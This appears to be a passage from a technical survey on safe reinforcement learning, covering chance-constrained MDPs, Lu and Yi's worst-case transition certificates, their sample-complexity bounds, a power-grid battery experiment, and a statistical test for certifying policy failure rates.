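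*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) therefore lets the policy depend on the remaining budget as well as the state and time. The constraint requires the total discounted cost to stay within a budget with probability at least 1 − δ. This method tracks the amount of cost, while the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tracks the probability of failure that the agent may still incur.

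The method divides the budget into small units so that it takes finitely many values, rounding the budget down and every cost up, and sets aside an allowance for costs in the distant future. A backward recursion, like the one for the stochastic viability kernel, then gives the probability of exceeding the budget. Since the transition probabilities are unknown, the learner samples each state-action pair and forms a set of distributions that fit the samples. The recursion uses the worst distribution in each set, which gives an upper bound, called a certificate, on a policy's failure probability.

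By placing the uncertainty on the transitions, this approach avoids testing each policy separately. Such testing would take a lot of data, since 20 states and two actions allow over a million deterministic policies even without memory. If the sets contain the true transition probabilities, every certified policy is safe, including one that the learner selects after looking at the data.

Lu and Yi prove that the data requirement grows in proportion to

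(states × actions) · [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ],

apart from logarithmic factors, where γ is the discount factor, ε the permitted loss of reward and ρ a safety margin. The learned policy meets the original limit and earns nearly as much as the best policy whose failure probability, computed with the rounded costs, is at least ρ below the limit. They also prove that no algorithm can need substantially less data in the worst case. The first term is the same as for learning without a constraint, and the second is the price of certifying safety close to the limit. Halving ρ quadruples it.

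These results assume that the learner can sample any state-action pair, as in a simulator, and that each pair has only a few possible outcomes. They also assume that a planner can find the best certified policy. Lu and Yi show that finding this policy is NP-hard even when the transitions are known and deterministic, because the task includes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. Approximate planners can still handle large problems when the transitions are known. Ayton and Williams replace the overall limit with a stricter condition on each possible history, which removes the dependence between parts of the policy. Their algorithm solved a problem with over 10¹³ states in three minutes, and its solutions were typically within a few percent of the optimum.

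Lu and Yi tested their method on a battery in a simulated power grid, where the total overload on the lines was allowed to exceed a threshold with probability at most 15 percent. With 5,000 samples per state-action pair, the method found the best policy in all 60 trials. A method that constrains expected cost instead returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples. With perfect knowledge, it would have earned only 0.2 percent less than Lu and Yi's method on this task, but it earned about 11 percent less in a smaller artificial problem. The benefit of constraining the probability directly depends heavily on the task.

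A second algorithm learns randomised policies from complete runs and tests the finished policy on fresh ones. It accepts the policy only if the measured failure rate is at least ρ/2 below the limit. The test requires 2·ln(2/ζ)/ρ² runs, where ζ is the permitted chance of a misleading result. With a limit of 5 percent, ρ = 0.02 and ζ = 0.01, the test needs about 26,500 runs, and the policy passes if at most 4 percent of them fail.

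The same test could certify the policies of Mestres and colleagues in their simulator. For the drone, 26,500 ten-second flights are about three days of simulated flying, after 91 days of training. The result would apply only to the simulator's dynamics and its mix of starting states. A designer who kept retraining until a policy passed would need a smaller ζ for each test, because every attempt gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass by luck.
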